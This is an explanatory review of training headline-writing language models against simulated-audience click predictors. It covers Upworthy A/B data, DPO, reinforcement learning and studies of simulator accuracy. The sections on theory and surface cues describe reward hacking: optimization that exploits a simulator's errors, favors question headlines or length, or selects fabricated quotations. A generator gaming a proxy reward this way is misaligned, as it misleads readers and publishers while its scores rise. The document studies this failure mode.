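# Optimizing headline generators against language-model audience simulators

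## How a prediction of clicks becomes a reward for a headline writer

A headline generator is a language model that writes headlines. An audience simulator is a language model that predicts how readers will respond to a text, here mainly whether they will click a headline. When the generator is optimized against the simulator, the generator drafts headlines, the simulator estimates how strongly each one would attract clicks, and a training or selection procedure favors the drafts with high estimates. The estimate is the reward, the number the procedure tries to increase. Simulators are attractive because they can score any headline immediately, while measuring real clicks takes readers and time. The risk is that the scores rise while real readers click no more than before, or click and find the article disappointing.

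### Headline tests and the Upworthy archive

Publishers use A/B tests to measure how well a headline attracts clicks. The website shows visitors different versions of the same item and counts how often each version is shown and clicked. A version's click-through rate (CTR) is its clicks divided by its showings. Because the website assigns versions at random, a difference in CTR too large to be due to chance must come from the versions themselves.

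The best-known public collection of such tests comes from Upworthy, a U.S. publisher founded in 2012 that tested every article before promoting it. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) released the records of 32,487 tests from January 2013 to April 2015, with 150,817 tested versions, about 538 million showings and 8.2 million clicks. Many varied the image as well as the wording, but *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) counted 17,681 that varied only the headline.

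Upworthy's writers drafted several combinations of headline and image for an article, and the website assigned each browser session to one of them. Editors watched the running counts on a dashboard and stopped a test when they thought they had seen enough. This tends to exaggerate the winner's lead, since an editor is more likely to stop while the lead looks large. Upworthy staff also told Matias and colleagues that the audience shifted from day to day. When a story about a celebrity spread on social media, the celebrity's fans could briefly make up most of a test's readers. Comparing headlines is therefore fair within a test but may not be across tests. The archive holds only totals for each version, with no data on individual readers or what they did after clicking.

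Part of the archive is unreliable. An outside scholar noticed that in some tests the versions had been shown suspiciously unequal numbers of times, when random assignment should make the numbers nearly equal (Matias, 2024). The likely cause was a web cache, which stores finished copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic. It seems to have served everybody one version until the copy expired, and then the next version, so that a test compared readers from different periods. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024), in *Author Correction*, estimate that the fault may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22%, and advise anyone studying cause and effect to drop all tests from 25 June 2013 through 10 January 2014. Seven research teams repeated their published analyses without the suspect tests, and none of their findings changed materially.

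### One pair of headlines, worked by hand

Even a properly randomized test provides weaker evidence than its click rates suggest. *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) shows two headlines from one Upworthy test on the death penalty. The headline "$3 Million Is What It Takes For A State To Legally Kill Someone" drew 19 clicks in 3,017 showings, a CTR of 0.63%. The other headline cited the execution of innocent people as reason enough to end the death penalty, then closed with the teaser "But This?". It drew 26 clicks in 2,974 showings, a CTR of 0.87%. Sudhir attributes this nearly 40% higher rate to the framing.

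Seven clicks separate the two. A two-proportion test compares the observed difference with the differences that chance would produce if both headlines had the same true rate. Pooling the counts puts that common rate at 45 clicks in 5,991 showings, or 0.751%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.00751 × 0.99249 × (1/3,017 + 1/2,974)) ≈ 0.00223

and the observed difference, 0.00244, is only about 1.1 times as large (z ≈ 1.1). Two equally attractive headlines would differ by this much or more in about 27% of such tests. The counts are compatible with a rival that is 2.5 times as attractive as the first headline, and also with one that is 23% less attractive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level, Upworthy would have needed nearly 20,000 showings of each headline.

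Most tests in the archive have little more data. By Ye and colleagues' figures, the average version was shown 3,569 times and got 54 clicks. A rival shown equally often would need at least 77 clicks to pass the 5% significance threshold. A predictor can still learn from thousands of labels this noisy, because chance errors tend to cancel across tests while a real effect of wording recurs. The amount of noise in the labels depends on how the predictor's builders derive them from the counts, which varies.

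Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, used ad texts with at least 2,000 showings each and labeled the one with the higher CTR as preferred. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Let AI Entertain You*, worked on email subject lines at the neighborhood network Nextdoor and required at least 300 sends and a gap of more than 10%. Under either rule, the death-penalty pair would count simply as a win for the headline with the higher click rate. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, would exclude it from their accuracy test, which includes only pairs whose difference is significant at the 5% level. In training, their two most accurate models fit either the raw counts or each headline's share of the combined click rates, which is 58% against 42% for this pair, so they learn less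 from a narrow lead than from a wide one.

### Four sources of reward

The most direct reward is live clicks on the generator's own drafts. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) uses this approach for advertisements. Its objective is the CTR of the generated text minus the CTR of a human-written text for the same ad. Live clicks avoid simulation error because they come from real readers. But collecting them is slow, and Ye and colleagues point out that news articles typically go stale within a day or two. It also means showing weak drafts to real readers. A publisher can reduce this waste with a bandit algorithm, which moves traffic toward the leading version during the test, but every new draft still needs readers.

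Logged A/B results already include readers' clicks, so using them doesn't require a new test. Sudhir describes fine-tuning on such results as the standard way to align a generator with engagement. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task. Here, past winners serve as examples to follow and past losers as examples to avoid. But the log covers only headlines tested years ago. A new draft has no click record, so the log alone cannot score it.

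A click-trained simulator fills that hole by generalizing from the log to new text. Jung and An fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on the Upworthy counts. In one version it reads a single headline *h* and returns a number ℓ(*h*), and the predicted click rate is

σ(*a* + ℓ(*h*))

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *a* stands for the pull of the article, shared by all headlines in the test. Without *a*, a dull headline on a fascinating article would get credit for the article. Jiang and colleagues handled the same problem by training on pairs of ads that differed only in their body text. Their model gives each text a score *r*, and the predicted chance that text 1 beats text 2 is σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂). Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of one point means 73%.

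A simulator that simply prompts a language model for a prediction needs no click data. Maiorano (2026), in *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, told the model that it was a typical American social-media news reader in 2014, showed it a headline and requested a click likelihood between 0 and 1. He compared this generic reader with a panel of ten personas, each with a fixed age group, gender, platform and level of news engagement. *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking* (2025) describes TextBO, a system that improves the prompts behind ad images. A language model rates each image from 1 to 5 on behalf of 200 personas based on real people's survey answers. For each persona, the system averages the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, so an even split between 3 and 4 counts as 3.5. The mean over all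 200 personas is the only feedback used to revise the prompt.

On clearly separated headline pairs, Jung and An's 8-billion-parameter model picked the real winner 53.7% of the time when it was only asked to choose, and more than 86% of the time after it was trained on clicks.

### Three ways to apply a reward

**Choosing the best of *n* drafts**, also called rejection sampling, leaves the generator unchanged. It writes *n* headlines, the simulator scores them all, and the publisher uses the one with the highest score. At Nextdoor, Zeng and colleagues found that the average reward score of the chosen subject line was 1.18 times that of a single draft when *n* was 2, and 1.42 times when *n* was 5, with no significant gain beyond that. These gains are on the simulator's scale, and the team warned that only an online test could show how far they carried over to users. Selection can also only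 find headlines that the generator already writes with some regularity.

**Fine-tuning on preferred drafts** changes the generator itself, in the simplest version by training it to reproduce those drafts. Zeng and colleagues tried this with email subject lines, for which the existing rule used the first words of the user's post. Their reward model rated the fine-tuned generator's line at least as highly as the rule's in 84% of cases, but 72% of those lines were identical to the rule's. The generator had mostly learned to copy the opening of the post, probably because the rule had won most of the training pairs.

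Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns from the loser as well and needs no separate reward model during training. Write π for the model in training and π₀ for a frozen copy of the starting model. For any headline *y*, let *m*(*y*) = log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)), which is positive if training has made that headline more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. For a winner *w* and a loser *l*, DPO minimizes

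loss = −log σ(β × (*m*(*w*) − *m*(*l*)))

At the start of training, both *m* values are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the winner gains probability relative to the loser. The constant β sets how quickly the loss levels off, and a larger β keeps the trained model closer to its starting point.

DPO needs only a choice between two texts. The pairs can come from logged tests, or a simulated audience can supply the training signal by picking the better of two new drafts. Plain DPO ignores how decisive a win was. Ye and colleagues print another Upworthy pair in which one headline got 120 clicks in 4,155 showings and the other got 41 in 4,080, a difference with a *z* of about 6. Plain DPO would give this pair the same label as the death-penalty pair, which had a *z* of 1.1.

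**Reinforcement learning** runs as a loop. The generator writes a text, the simulator scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring texts more likely and low-scoring texts less likely before the next round of drafts. The drafts change as the generator changes, so the simulator soon has to score texts unlike those it learned from. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Jiang and colleagues maximize the average of

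*r*(*x*, *y*) − β × KL(π, π₀) − λ × length(*y*)

Here *x* is the advertiser's original text, *y* is the new version and *r* is the score from the click-trained reward model. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the drift penalty, which is the average of *m*(*y*), as defined above, over the texts that the trained model now writes. If training has made a text eight times as likely as before, its *m* is log 8, or about 2.1. With β at 0.1, that text needs about 0.21 points of extra reward to offset the penalty. With β at zero, only the score and the length would count. The team added the length penalty because the model tended to write texts that were too long.

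*Beyond Quality* (2025) applies the same kind of drift penalty to ad headlines, with a composite reward for a whole set of headlines written in one pass. In both systems, the penalty limits how far the model's probabilities move from the starting model's. It does not depend on whether a headline is true, so a false headline that the starting model would readily have written receives little penalty.

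### Two gaps between the score and a good headline

A rising reward can mislead in two ways. One is that the simulator may predict clicks that readers do not make. Live clicks avoid this problem because they are not predictions. A held-out A/B test checks a simulator directly by testing headlines on real readers and never using the results to train the simulator or the generator.

The other gap is between real clicks and what readers value, and it would remain even if the simulator were perfect. Jung and An write that they predict clicks, "not reader benefit or quality". Jiang and colleagues note a similar problem in advertising, where CTR usually stands in for purchases because purchases, the true goal, are too rare to give a steady signal. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) treats clickbait as the extreme outcome of amplifying cues that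 are legitimate in moderation. If that is right, rewarding clicks first makes a flat headline livelier and then makes it misleading, with no sharp line where the reward becomes harmful.

Upworthy's history shows that a publisher can grow quickly on real clicks before this gap causes trouble. At the end of 2013, observers called it the fastest-growing media company in the world, and many publishers copied its style. In March 2015 its co-founder Peter Koechley apologized, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year", and in 2016 Facebook changed its ranking to show less content in that style. No simulator was involved, and Upworthy's click tests were unlikely to reveal the problem because the style was winning clicks. The episode does not measure how many readers felt cheated, but it shows why closing the first gap is not enough. A more accurate simulator could even lead a generator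 to effective clickbait faster.

### The full loop and the systems closest to it

The full loop would combine a language-model audience, a headline generator trained on the audience's scores, and a live test on readers. In November 2026, Jung and An wrote that a click-trained simulator like theirs could serve as the reward model for systems that generate content for clicks, but called the idea "untested". This was a brief aside in an appendix, not the result of a systematic search, so others may have tested it.

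Several published systems contain most of the loop. At Nextdoor, Zeng and colleagues used a language model fine-tuned on clicks from A/B tests to choose between two subject lines. User sessions rose by 1% in a live test, but the generator in that test was prompted rather than trained. Jiang and colleagues trained a generator against a reward learned from clicks and tested it live on Facebook, but it wrote the body text of ads. Sudhir trained a generator on real headlines, using logged results instead of a simulated audience, and reports catchiness scores and human evaluations but no live click test. TextBO relies entirely on a simulated audience, but it revises image prompts and doesn't train a headline writer.

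## Why optimization magnifies a simulator's errors: the theory

Without a live test of the full loop, predictions have to rely on statistics and on experiments with other reward models. Both start from the fact that a procedure that favors high scores also favors errors that raise scores.

### Why the winning draft's score is too high

Write the simulator's score for a draft as

*S* = *A* + *E*

where *A* is the draft's true appeal to readers and *E* is the simulator's error, both measured from the average draft. Suppose that they are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. This simulator is useful but imperfect, and it would rank two random drafts correctly 75% of the time.

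If the generator writes 16 drafts and publishes the one with the highest score, the winner's score will overstate its appeal. Scores have variance 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 1.77 × 1.41 ≈ 2.50. Appeal and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average they contribute equally to a high score. The winner's expected true appeal is therefore about 1.25, and the other 1.25 is error. The expected average error over all 16 drafts is still zero. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

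With 1,000 drafts, the winner's expected score is 4.58 and its true appeal is 2.29. The gap between them has grown from 1.25 with 16 drafts to 2.29, but true appeal has also grown by more than 80%, so the publisher is better off. A growing gap alone therefore does not prove harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derived the general version of this result and concluded that independent error of this kind cannot by itself make the true reward fall.

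The damage from optimization depends on which drafts the simulator overrates, so the size of its errors is a poor guide to the danger. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same constant for every output. The ranking is still correct, so choosing the best of *n* does no damage.

### When true appeal falls

True appeal can fall when the simulator's errors are rare but enormous. Suppose the simulator in the example above wildly overrates one draft in 1,000 for reasons unrelated to the draft's appeal, and these overratings vary so widely that the draft with the largest one in a batch always wins. The winner then has only average appeal.

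| Drafts | True appeal of winner, normal errors only | True appeal of winner, with rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 5,000 | 2.60 | 0.02 |

A batch of 16 rarely contains an overrated draft, but a batch of 5,000 almost always does, and by then picking the top scorer no longer improves quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general form of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If errors are independent of quality and heavy-tailed, with extreme values much more common than under a normal distribution, then selecting for ever higher scores eventually returns true quality to its starting average. They found that scores from two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails, but they did not test click simulators. A simulator that scores on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 1 or 1 to 5, can only make errors of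 limited size, whereas the score ℓ(*h*) of a click-trained simulator has no built-in limit.

A fixed scale does not help against the other cause, a surface cue that the simulator favors but that reduces real clicks. Suppose that a simulator favors question headlines, as one of the models Jung and An queried does. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) estimates from Upworthy tests that phrasing a headline as a question lowers its click rate by about 0.12 percentage points. The median headline in Jung and An's training data had a click rate of 1.0%, so suppose that statements get 1.00% and questions 0.88%.

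If 30% of the generator's drafts are questions, its average click rate is 0.964%. If the drafts are otherwise equal, the question bonus decides the winner, so the highest-scoring of 4 drafts is a question 76% of the time and the highest-scoring of 16 is a question 99.7% of the time. Reinforcement learning would have the same effect by making questions more likely with every round. The simulated score rises as questions become more common, but the click rate falls, reaching 0.88% once every headline is a question. That is a loss of 9%, or 12% for a generator that had started with only statements.

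In practice, drafts also differ in real appeal, which can hide the loss. Suppose that, apart from the question effect, their true click rates vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and that the simulator tracks this variation as well as it did in the first example. Without the question bonus, choosing the best of 16 would raise the average click rate from 0.964% to about 1.09%. With a bonus large enough to outweigh everything else, the choice is effectively among the four or five questions in the batch, and the click rate stays at about 0.96%. The publisher would see no drop, but would also gain nothing from selection.

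A question mark can do only limited harm because it is either there or not. Cues that come in degrees can do more because the generator can keep increasing them. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where people stop wanting longer answers. Emotional intensity could work the same way in headlines.

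### The rise-then-fall curve

Gao and colleagues measured this pattern in 2022. Because human labels would have been too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human and treated its preferences as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then optimized answers against the smaller models and scored the results with the original. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the original's rose at first and later fell.

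For choosing the best of *n*, the true reward closely followed

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*), with *d* = √(log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*)

The quantity under the root is the drift from the starting model, measured as KL divergence. The constant α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true reward is 0.90 at 16 drafts, peaks at 1.00 near 147 drafts and falls to 0.66 at 60,000. The team chose the formula using data on up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

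For reinforcement learning, the formula was *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*), and the same gain required far more drift. The amount of drift that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. The size of the model that wrote the answers hardly affected the amount of drift at which the peak occurred.

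Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO-style training, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the true reward. Correcting for length did not remove the decline.

Later work has shown that the curve is common but not inevitable. Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four patterns as selection gets stronger: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and decline from the start. They prove that the curve turns at most once, provided that true reward, plotted against score rank, also turns at most once. They also propose softer selection, which picks a draft at random but gives higher-scoring drafts better odds. In one simulation where the proxy's scores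 were wrong only for the top 5% of responses, well-tuned soft selection beat always taking the highest score by 10% from about 50 drafts onward. Tuning requires some measurements of the true reward, which for headlines means real clicks.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the role of training data. In their model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

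√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the drift allowed. Once *K* exceeds roughly log *M*, more drift brings no further gain and risks over-optimization. In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the peak true reward followed √log *M* closely. Ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of drift. A publisher that collects more headline tests should therefore expect a better simulator, but not one that it can optimize against without limit.

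These experiments all used models to judge quality, mostly on general assistant tasks. They support the shape of the curve, but they don't show how many drafts or how much drift it would take for real headline clicks to start falling.

### Why accuracy on human headlines is not enough

A simulator's accuracy on human-written pairs is an average over headlines that people chose to write. But optimization selects the drafts that score highest, which may be the ones the simulator misjudges.

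Suppose 1% of human headlines contain a fabricated quotation, readers dislike these headlines, and the simulator gives them its top score. Only about 2% of random pairs include such a headline, so a simulator that ranks all the remaining pairs correctly has a pair accuracy of at least 98%. If a generator also fabricates quotations in 1% of its drafts, 63% of its batches of 100 drafts will contain at least one such headline, and the simulator will choose one each time. If people never write a certain kind of headline, pair accuracy on human headlines doesn't measure how well the simulator scores that kind.

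Even with human-written headlines, finding the best of several is harder than ranking a clear pair. Jung and An's count-trained model ranked 87.4% of the clearly separated pairs correctly. From full sets, which averaged about four headlines, it picked the one with the highest observed click rate 47.0% of the time. Picking at random would have succeeded 25.1% of the time. Some of the model's misses must reflect noise in the click counts.

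There is some evidence that simulators generalize to unfamiliar headlines. When Jung and An removed all pairs with question headlines from one click-trained model's training data, its accuracy on question pairs did not measurably change, give or take about 2 points. But people wrote those test headlines too, and no generator had optimized them for the simulator's scores.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a reward's accuracy among the best responses affects the outcome of training more than its average accuracy does. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses a similar idea to decide when to stop adding candidates to a pool, by measuring how true quality changes with score rank. For headlines, this would mean showing readers some of the generator's lower-scoring drafts as well as its highest-scoring ones.

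### What averaging can and cannot remove

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Persson and colleagues split each answer into the model's long-run average for that headline and random noise around it. Averaging *K* independent answers divides the variance of the noise by *K* but leaves the long-run average, including any bias in it, unchanged.

Polling many personas has the same limit if one underlying model plays them all. Suppose that each persona's error has variance 1 and that any two personas' errors have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the panel's average error is then

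0.5 + 0.5/*K*

which never falls below 0.5, however large the panel. In the best-of-16 example, a panel of 200 would raise the winner's true appeal from 1.25 to 1.44. With fully independent errors it would reach 1.76, almost the 1.77 of a perfect simulator.

Averaging can even make a shared bias more harmful, because it reduces the random noise that was masking the bias. Suppose two drafts are equally appealing, but one is a question and gets a bonus of 0.5, and each answer has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The question wins 64% of the time with one answer per draft, 87% with ten, and practically always with 100.

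The available measurements are consistent with this. Persson and colleagues averaged ten answers per headline, and the uncorrected simulator still recovered only 39% of the real question effect. Jung and An asked Claude Opus 5.5 for five votes per pair at high reasoning effort, and the majority vote was right on 73.7% of pairs, far below the accuracy of the click-trained models.

### What a drift penalty prevents

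A drift penalty can keep out gibberish that happens to score well. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty limited how far training went, as stopping early would, but it did not improve the true reward at any given amount of drift. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The penalty does little to limit a cue that is already common. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal trained model multiplies the starting probability of each headline by exp(*r*/β), where *r* is the reward, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. If questions get a reward bonus of 0.5 and β is 0.1, the odds of a question rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. A generator that started with 30% questions would end with 98%. Raising β to 1 would hold the share to 41%, but it would weaken optimization for real appeal just as much.

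The drift penalty can also fail to prevent rare, huge errors. Making a one-in-a-million headline appear in 1% of outputs adds only about 0.08 units of drift, because the other 99% barely change. At a β of 0.1, the penalty is 0.008 points of reward. If the simulator overrates that headline by 1,000 points, the average score rises by 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed rewards, the average score can grow without limit while drift shrinks toward zero. They did not find such an exploit in the reward model they attacked. Using its highest-scoring adversarial text 1% of the time would have added more than 13 units of drift for a gain of about 0.02 points.

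## What simulated readers get wrong in real headline tests

Past headline tests record which of several headlines for the same article real readers clicked more, so they can show which headlines a simulator overrates. Several studies have compared simulators with these records. None trained a generator, so any claim about how a simulator's errors would affect a generator is an inference.

### Asking for a prediction and training on clicks

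Jung and An made the most detailed comparison, using the Upworthy archive without the months in which randomization was suspect. They used tests created before 1 October 2014 for training and later ones for evaluation. From each later test, they took the pair of headlines with the clearest significant difference in click rate, among headlines that ran with the same image and lead paragraph. This gave 2,892 test pairs, on which random guessing would score 50%.

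| Simulator | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters), asked | 53.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, asked | 62.8% |
| Simple classifier trained on clicks, using word counts | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, asked, with ten similar solved pairs in the prompt | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked | 72.1% |
| Simple classifier trained on clicks, using sentence embeddings | 74.7% |
| Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, click-trained | 83.2% |
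| Qwen3-8B, click-trained | 86.5% |

Access to click data mattered far more than model size. The click-trained model with 0.6 billion parameters beat Opus 5.5 by 11 points. Even a simple classifier using sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning) did slightly better than Opus. The click-trained 8B model still reached 77.8% when trained on a random quarter of the data, about 1,900 sets of headlines.

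One test pair shows the kind of mistake that asked models make. "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" had a click rate of 1.20%, compared with 0.27% for "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" Opus and the asked 8B model both picked the Batman headline, while the click-trained 8B model picked the winner. Jung and An chose this pair because the asked models got it wrong, so it doesn't show how common the error is.

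Models asked to pick the better headline were also inconsistent. When Jung and An swapped the order of the two headlines, Sonnet 5.5 changed its pick in 28% of pairs and the smaller Haiku 5.5 in 33%. Haiku was right on 60.3% of 600 pairs through one access route and on 53.2% through another, which added its own instructions and left more pairs unanswered. A reward based on such a model's picks could therefore change because of a software update, even if the headlines and the model stayed the same.

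### Question marks and other surface cues

To see which wording each simulator favored, Jung and An then measured seven surface cues: question marks, digits, length, negation, emphasis, first-person words and second-person words. For each cue, they correlated the difference between paired headlines with the real winner and with each simulator's pick. A positive correlation means the headline with more of the cue tended to win or be picked.

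Headlines with question marks tended to lose in the real tests (correlation −0.174). The prompted 8B model's correlation had the wrong sign, at +0.075. Opus's had the right sign but was less than half as strong as the real one, at −0.072. The click-trained language models came close to the real value, with correlations from −0.153 to −0.187 depending on the training method.

These correlations look small partly because most pairs contain no question. If a share *q* of pairs match a question against a statement, and the question wins a share *p* of those, the correlation is about

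√*q* × (2*p* − 1)

About a quarter of the test pairs contain a question mark. At that share, the real correlation implies that questions beat statements only about a third of the time. When asked, the 8B model picked the question in about 58% of these pairs, and Opus picked it in about 43%. The 8B model trained on clicks picked it in about a third, as real readers did.

Random mistakes cannot explain why the asked 8B model's correlation with question marks has the wrong sign. If a simulator's accuracy *a* is above 0.5 and its mistakes are unrelated to question marks, they multiply the real correlation by 2*a* − 1, which shrinks it but keeps its sign. For the asked 8B model, that would give −0.013, but the measured correlation was +0.075. The prompt's wording does not explain the reversal either. The correlation was still positive, at +0.101, when Jung and An asked which headline had the higher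 click rate instead of which one the model would click.

The evidence of a specific bias in Opus is weaker. The same calculation gives −0.077 for a simulator as accurate as Opus, almost exactly what Opus scored. Jung and An's main test uses a stricter comparison, adding random errors to the embedding classifier until it is only as accurate as Opus. That degraded classifier would have a correlation of about −0.144, twice the size of Opus's. By either standard, a generator rewarded by Opus would be penalized too little for writing questions.

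Simulated readers also favor longer headlines more consistently than real readers do, even after training on clicks. At Upworthy, the correlation between length and winning was +0.118, compared with +0.171 for Opus's picks and +0.160 for those of the click-trained 8B model. Even a good predictor can exaggerate the effect of length. If the longer headline wins 55% of pairs and nothing else helps to predict the winner, the most accurate policy is to pick the longer headline every time. Shorter headlines would then lose every comparison used to train the generator.

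### Why 86.5% flatters the simulator

Jung and An's accuracy figures cover only headline pairs that they selected for clear differences. They excluded a third of the later tests, which had no suitable pair. Among the remaining pairs, the click-trained 0.6B model's accuracy fell from 87.1% on the third with the widest gaps in click rate to 79.8% on the third with the narrowest.

A publisher usually needs to choose the best of several drafts. The click-trained 8B model chose the best headline from a full set 46.1% of the time, about as often as the count-trained version described earlier. Random choice would be right about 25% of the time. Choosing among drafts from a single generator could be even harder if they resemble one another more than the headlines Upworthy's editors chose to test.

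Ye and colleagues got similar results in the November 2024 version of *LOLA*. They split the archive's headline-only tests at random instead of by date and measured how often each method found the headline with the highest click rate.

| Method | Best headline found |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, asked | 29.8% |
| GPT-4, asked | 37.9% |
| GPT-4, asked, with two solved examples | 40.0% |
| OpenAI embeddings with linear regression on clicks | 46.3% |
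| Llama-3-8B, click-trained | 46.9% |
| GPT-4o, click-trained | 48.8% |

The paper gives 33.0% as the rate for random guessing, but its breakdown of headlines per test implies about 25%, so the lead over chance may be larger than it appears. GPT-4 learned little from the solved examples about what readers click. It still scored 38.8% when the researchers deliberately gave it examples with the wrong headlines marked as winners.

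In the abstract of the version published in *Marketing Science*, Ye and colleagues still conclude that no method based purely on language models finds the best headline with high accuracy. They therefore use the models' predictions only to guide live experiments, whose results can correct the predictions.

People did no better than chance on a similar task. Ye and colleagues showed students pairs of Upworthy headlines with significantly different click rates and asked which was more attractive. In the larger of two surveys, 339 students picked the headline with the higher click rate 51.6% of the time. Students in 2024 may differ from Upworthy's readers a decade earlier, and people don't always click the headline they find more attractive. Still, the result suggests that an editor reviewing the headlines a simulator ranks highest may not notice when the ranking is wrong.

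### How little wording alone predicts

An older study suggests that the task itself is part of the difficulty. *Anticipating Attention* (Hagar, Diakopoulos and DeWilde, 2021) analyzed 140,918 headline tests from 293 news domains. Publishers ran the tests on their home and section pages between 2015 and 2020, using software from the analytics company Chartbeat. The researchers trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on features of the text, the website and the date. The model picked the winner in 61% of two-headline tests and 40% of four-headline tests.

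Newer language models would probably improve on that. But the study also gives a rough limit on accuracy that does not depend on the model, because publishers sometimes tested the same headlines more than once. Repeats of two-headline tests agreed on the winner 74% of the time, and repeats of four-headline tests 56% of the time. The audience, the day or the website could differ between repeats, and some repeats had too little data for a confident result. A simulator that sees only the wording must give the same answer each time, so it cannot match both results when they conflict. Jung and An's 86.5% can exceed the 74% because it comes from one publisher and includes only pairs with a clear winner.

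Single cues predicted very little across these sites. Hagar and colleagues found that, of the individual cues in their final model, the word "this" had the strongest correlation with a headline's performance, at only 0.052. The model did not include the question mark. Shorter headlines did very slightly better, with a correlation of −0.020 for the number of characters, whereas longer headlines tended to win at Upworthy. The two studies measured the effect of length differently, and both effects are small. But they have opposite signs, so a simulator trained on one publisher's clicks could push another publisher's headlines in the wrong direction.

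That warning applies to all the Upworthy results, which come from one English-language publisher whose readers arrived mostly through social media between 2013 and 2015. Preferences seem to have been fairly stable within that period. Ye and colleagues repeated one analysis with a split by date, and accuracy hardly changed. That check does not show how readers respond to headlines today, after a decade of changes in social media and headline writing.

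Jung and An also went beyond headline tests, using data from a news site where each reader saw a list of different articles. They asked Sonnet 5.5 which article the reader had clicked. It was right 28.7% of the time from the headlines alone and 38.1% when it also saw the reader's past clicks, compared with about 22% for random guessing. An 8B model trained on clicks and given the same reading history had no clear advantage over Sonnet. When the choice is between different articles, knowing a reader's past clicks can improve predictions more than training on clicks does.

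In pairwise comparisons of watch time on short videos, no method that ignored the viewer's history exceeded 56.2% accuracy, including an 8B model trained on watch records. The result may not carry over to news articles, but it matters for clickbait, where an obvious remedy is to reward predicted attention instead of predicted clicks. That reward would be mostly noise if reading time is as hard to predict from a headline as watch time is from a caption.

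### A panel of personas against one generic reader

Giving the simulator a more detailed audience does not necessarily make it more accurate. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* compares a panel of ten demographic personas with a single generic reader on 190 Upworthy tests in which one headline significantly beat every rival. The generic reader was more accurate, even though both methods averaged 30 scores per headline, with three from each persona in the panel.

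The panel found the best headline in 39.1% of tests with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 42.0% with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The generic reader found it in 54.8% and 61.7%, respectively. The panel's full rankings were also close to random. On a scale from 0 (no agreement with the real ranking) to 1 (perfect agreement), the panel scored less than 0.1 with either model, and the generic reader scored about 0.34.

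Maiorano repeated the analysis, excluding the period when randomization was suspect. The generic reader still found the best headline more often with both models, although its advantage in full rankings was no longer statistically clear with Gemini. The panel did better in supplementary data from Reddit, where it found the title with the highest share of upvotes in 40.3% of cases, compared with 30.2% for the generic reader. But neither method's full ranking of the Reddit titles was clearly related to the real ranking. The Reddit data also measured votes instead of clicks, and the titles had appeared at different times instead of in a randomized test, so the result doesn't show when personas help.

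The study does not identify why the panel did worse on headlines. Role-play may be part of the reason. Jung and An asked three models to predict which headline had the higher click rate and, separately, to say which one they would click as a reader. All three were 2.5 to 10.3 points less accurate when answering as readers. Jung and An also tried a panel of eight personas written by a language model from examples of real winning and losing headlines. With weights fitted to click data, this panel reached 71.0% accuracy on 600 pairs, about the same as Opus without personas. Maiorano's personas had only fixed demographic descriptions, so his result may not apply to panels based on richer data, such as the 200 survey-based personas in TextBO. He discloses a commercial interest in tools that simulate responses to marketing text.

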